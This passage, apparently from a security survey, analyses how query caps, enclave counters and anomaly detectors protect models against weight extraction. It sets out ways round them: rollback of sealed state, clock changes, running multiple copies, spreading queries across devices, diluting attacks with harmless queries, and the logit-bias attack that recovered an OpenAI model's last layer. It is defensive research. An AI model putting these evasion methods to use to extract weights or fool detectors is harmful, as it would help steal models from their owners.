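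Published query counts have fallen sharply before. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues recovered a 210-parameter network with about 65,500 queries, when an earlier attack had used 4.2 million. An owner who sets a cap just below the lowest published count is therefore assuming that nobody will improve the attack while the model is still worth stealing.

The query formulas that Zheng and colleagues give for each stage of their attack can be used to make rough estimates for larger blocks. A gated block with 4,096 inputs, 32 attention heads and 14,336 hidden units, about the size of a block in LLaMA-3 8B, would take 10.9 million queries in total, or about six days at 20 queries a second. If the enclave held only the feed-forward part, the attack would take 36 × 14,336 = 516,096 queries, or about seven hours. Both figures extrapolate from smaller blocks with random weights, and LLaMA's attention differs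 from the kind they attacked.

Without a query cap, the speed of the hardware limits how fast an attacker can send queries. Shi and Fu calculate that their attacks would take between 27 hours and 33 days if each query took between 10 and 100 milliseconds and the attacker sent them one at a time. They suggest rate limits as a defence, and Noman and colleagues suggest combining limits with rounding, but neither group tested its suggestion.

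### What a cap costs honest users

A language model runs every generated token through all its layers. If the enclave holds a block from one of those layers, each token sends one activation into the enclave and brings one back, which counts as one query in the table. A model that produces 20 tokens a second therefore makes 20 queries a second, or 72,000 an hour, which is more than Huckelberry and colleagues needed to copy an image classifier.

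Under a cap of 10,000 tokens a day, the same user could generate text for 8 minutes and 20 seconds a day. Prompt tokens also cross the boundary, so prompts and answers together could contain only about 7,500 English words. For the attack that needs the fewest queries on a gated transformer block to take a year, the owner would have to allow no more than 734 tokens a day, or 37 seconds of text. For a single linear layer with 4,096 inputs, the limit would be 11 tokens a day.

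The enclave must also count tokens rather than calls. When a language model generates text, it stores its earlier results, so a block processes only the newest token. But a block processes a whole prompt at once, and the GPU normally needs the block's output for every token in it. An attacker could therefore put thousands of chosen activations into one call, and an enclave that counted calls would record a single query. Counting tokens would also slow the attack by Zheng and colleagues a little, because many of their queries contain two or seven tokens. Their 268,088 queries for the gated block amount to roughly 700,000 tokens.

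Query caps work better when legitimate use is light. Suppose a doorbell classifies one photograph per visitor and has 50 visitors a day. Under a cap of 50 queries a day, collecting 50,000 labels would take 2.7 years. If the same doorbell checked ten video frames a second to detect visitors, it would make 864,000 queries a day, and a cap that allowed this use would be too high to stop distillation. The label-only attacks of Ito and colleagues need so many queries that the device's normal speed would probably prevent them without a cap.

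### Several devices

A cap applies to one device or account, but copies of a product usually contain the same weights, so an attacker can combine the answers from multiple copies. With 100 devices, a cap of 10,000 queries per device per day allows a million queries daily. The smaller attack on the Qwen layer then takes ten days instead of 2.7 years, and the attack on the 100,480-parameter network takes three days instead of ten months.

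Splitting queries across devices works best when the attacker can choose the queries in advance. In the smaller Qwen attack, 9,437,184 of the 9,881,280 queries measure curvature around 64 starting points, so different devices could handle different starting points without waiting for each other. Bends in a label border are also largely independent of each other. The attack by Zheng and colleagues is harder to divide because its later stages depend on the results of earlier ones, but the attacker can still split the queries within each stage.

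Buying 100 phones is expensive, but opening 100 accounts with an online service may cost almost nothing unless the service checks identities. An owner who ships a model inside an enclave can require each customer to register before receiving the weights. This makes extra copies harder to obtain, although an attacker could still recruit other customers or infect their devices.

### Keeping count inside an enclave

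*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that runs a whole network inside an SGX enclave on the customer's own computer and enforces a query limit there. The customer downloads the enclave's program, which they can inspect, and starts it. The processor then produces a signed report confirming that this program is running in a genuine enclave. After checking the report, the model's owner sends the maximum number of queries and the weights, encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt them.

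The enclave then seals this information by encrypting it with a key available only to the same program on the same processor. The customer's computer keeps the sealed file on its ordinary disk, and no further contact with the owner is necessary. Before each classification, the enclave compares a counter with the maximum. If the customer has used up the allowance, the enclave returns an error. Otherwise, it adds one to the counter and answers.

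MLCapsule caps the total number of queries, which suits a prepaid service. Hanzlik and colleagues note that Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries for image analysis at the time. At that price, 50,000 labels would cost $75, the roughly three million queries of Carlini and colleagues about $4,450, and 5.3 billion queries about $8 million. The cap does not limit a customer who can buy more queries, and distillation is cheap at this price.

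#### Restoring an old count

An SGX enclave loses its memory when it stops, so after a restart it has to read the count from the sealed file. The enclave can detect any change to the file, but the customer can still copy it. Suppose the maximum is 1,000. The customer copies the file when the count is zero, makes 1,000 queries, puts the old file back, restarts the enclave and makes 1,000 more. They can repeat this as often as they like. This is called a rollback attack, and Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge that SGX is vulnerable to it.

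Their security proof does not rule it out. The proof shows that the enclave reveals no more about the weights than an online model answering the same queries would. Its definition of security doesn't limit how many queries the attacker may make, so the proof would hold even if the counter did nothing. The proof also assumes that the customer cannot access the enclave's stored state.

Hanzlik and colleagues point to hardware counters and to groups of computers that jointly track the state. Such a counter can only go up. Each time the enclave seals its state, it advances the counter and writes the new value into the file. If the counter is at 57 after a restart and the file contains 12, the file is old and the enclave does not run. The enclave has to advance the counter before it releases an answer. Otherwise, the customer could read the answer and cut the power before the count changed.

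Advancing such a counter for every token would be slow and wear out its storage. At 20 tokens a second, the counter would advance a million times in 14 hours. The enclave can instead advance it once for every 1,000 queries and keep the exact count in its own memory. After a crash, the enclave has to treat the whole batch as used, so an honest customer may lose up to 1,000 queries.

Hardware support for keeping a query count varies. Many phones have a small area of flash storage, called a replay-protected memory block, that an enclave can use to detect old data. Intel once supplied counters and a trusted clock with SGX but later removed them from its Linux software. A system built on SGX may therefore need a separate security chip or a server to keep the count.

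#### Running several copies

Every copy of the enclave's program on the same processor can derive the same key. The customer can therefore start ten copies from one sealed file, each with a count of zero and an allowance of 1,000, and get 10,000 answers without restoring anything. A hardware counter prevents this only if all the copies share it and check it before answering. If each new copy could create its own counter, each would get a fresh allowance.

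#### Changing the date

A daily cap requires a clock that the attacker can't change. If the enclave gets the date from the operating system, the attacker can use up the day's 10,000 queries in just over eight minutes, move the date forward and continue. The enclave can reject an earlier date, but it can't tell whether a later date is false or the device was switched off overnight.

The owner can avoid this by capping the total number of queries, as MLCapsule does, or by having the enclave fetch a signed date from a server. The enclave should include a new random number in each request for the date so the attacker can't reuse an old reply. The owner could also enforce a per-second cap with a slow calculation inside the enclave instead of a clock, but this would delay honest users, and an attacker could run several copies of the enclave at once.

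#### Asking the owner each time

Hanzlik and colleagues also describe a version that keeps the count on the owner's server. Before each query, the customer sends the owner a hash of the input, a short code computed from it. The owner signs the hash, and the enclave answers only if the signature matches the input. The hash should reveal little about the input. It must also be practically impossible to find two inputs with the same hash, because otherwise one signature would authorize queries on both.

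Restoring old files or changing the date no longer helps the attacker, because the count is out of their reach. But as described, the signature depends only on the input, so the attacker could reuse it for the same input. This would be harmless if the enclave always returned the same answer, but if it added fresh noise, the attacker could use one signature to repeat the query thousands of times and average the answers. Adding a serial number to each signature would prevent this only if the enclave kept a record of the numbers it had already accepted, which would make rollback a problem again.

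The other difficulty is that each signature requires an exchange with the server. One signature per photograph may be acceptable, but a language model with a shielded block would need one for each token. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, the exchanges alone would limit the model to 20 tokens a second. The system would also no longer work offline.

These counters don't help if the attacker can break into the enclave. Hanzlik and colleagues built their prototype on SGX shortly after other researchers found a way to extract its secret keys, and they advised against using the SGX hardware of the time. An attacker who can decrypt the sealed file can read the weights directly, without making queries.

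### Spotting unusual queries

An enclave could look for query patterns that suggest an attack instead of stopping everyone after a fixed number of queries. It can inspect the inputs without sending them to the owner, so the customer keeps their privacy. Hanzlik and colleagues added PRADA, a detector developed by Juuti and colleagues, to MLCapsule. PRADA compares each new query with a stored set of earlier ones and adds it only if it is far enough from all of them. The set grows steadily with ordinary queries but more slowly during many attacks, because they make small changes to the same input.

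They measured how long the check takes but relied on the earlier work for how well it catches attacks. With 3,000 stored images, roughly the number kept after 5,000 ordinary queries, the check took 35 to 38 milliseconds for tiny images. For larger photographs of traffic signs it took 2.2 seconds, five times as long as outside the enclave. The image classifier VGG-16 took only 1.1 seconds to run in the same kind of enclave on images of similar size. Much of the delay comes from limited memory, since SGX then left only about 90 MB for an application.

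A language model would put a much heavier load on this kind of detector. At 20 tokens a second, 5,000 queries take just over four minutes. Storing 3,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each would take about 49 MB, and comparing a new activation with all of them would take about 12 million multiplications. A square linear layer of that width needs about 17 million, so the check would take nearly as much computation as the layer it protects. The stored set is also part of the enclave's state, so an attacker who can restore an old state file can erase the detector's record of the queries made since that file was saved.

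At these volumes, even a low error rate produces frequent false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged one honest query in 100,000, someone who generated text for an hour a day would trigger it about every day and a half. Shutting down the model at the first alarm would then be unacceptable, but waiting for more evidence would let an attacker collect more answers.

Hanzlik and colleagues also built their own detector for an attack that uses specially made images to infer details such as a network's architecture and training method. They trained it on 4,500 of these images and 4,500 ordinary images of digits. It classified all 1,000 test images correctly and took less than a millisecond per image. They caution that the attack was not designed to avoid detection, so a later version could be much harder to detect.

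#### How attackers can avoid detection

An attacker who knows how the detector works can mix in harmless queries to avoid detection. Suppose about 60% of queries normally enlarge the detector's stored set, as in the example of 3,000 images from 5,000 queries. If attack queries never enlarge the set and harmless ones always do, sending three harmless queries for every two attack queries produces the same 60% rate. The attack then takes 2.5 times as many queries, which hinders it but may not stop it.

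The attacker can also spread related queries over several devices. In the smaller Qwen attack, each of the 64 starting points has 147,456 queries clustered around it, which would be conspicuous on one device. With 1,000 devices, each would receive only about 147 queries from each cluster. A detector that combined the histories of all devices could still find the pattern, but the devices would have to send their queries to a server, which would reduce customers' privacy.

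Distillation may be hard to detect because its queries can be ordinary photographs or text, each sent only once. The same is true of regression on a linear layer if genuine activations are varied enough. Both attacks are also among those in the table that need the fewest queries. The most conspicuous attack, which makes hundreds of thousands of queries around each bend in the boundary between labels, is already the slowest. Detection therefore adds the most protection where an ordinary query cap is already strong.

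Unlike an anonymous online service, MLCapsule ties each enclave to a known customer, and setting up a new enclave takes some effort, so the owner can refuse further service to anyone caught attacking the model. But the customer controls the network connection and can block a report from the enclave. The owner could make the enclave stop unless it reports regularly, but then it couldn't work offline for long periods.

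### Stealing a commercial model's last layer

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries. The attack involved no enclave and used only the ordinary customer interface. They also worked out the width of a larger model, gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

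A language model's last layer turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*, so every possible list of scores lies in an *h*-dimensional subspace. An attacker who collects slightly more than *h* complete lists can find *h* by counting how many are linearly independent. The subspace also gives the last layer's weights, up to an unknown *h*-by-*h* mixing of the internal numbers. Shi and Fu also point out this ambiguity.

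The service returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token. Suppose the most likely token has a score of 9 and another token has a score of 2. Adding 10 to the second score makes it 12, so that token appears in the answer. The logarithms of the two probabilities then differ by 12 − 9 = 3. Subtracting the added 10 gives −7, the original difference between the scores. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives every token's score relative to that of the most likely token.

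OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack was so cheap that a query limit tight enough to prevent it would also have restricted many ordinary customers, who pay for queries. Restricting how customers can combine altered scores with returned probabilities affects far fewer of them.

An enclave that shielded a whole language model but returned the score of every token in the vocabulary would be easier to attack than OpenAI's service was, because the device's owner would get all the scores from each query without having to alter any. For a model with an internal width of 4,096, the score lists from slightly more than 4,096 sufficiently varied tokens would reveal the subspace that contains them. A model producing 20 tokens a second generates that many in under four minutes. The enclave could prevent this by choosing the next token itself and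 returning only that token.

The attack has not led to anyone stealing a whole commercial model by the same route. In August 2026, Shi and Fu still considered it an open problem to infer an inner block's responses from a language model's final outputs.
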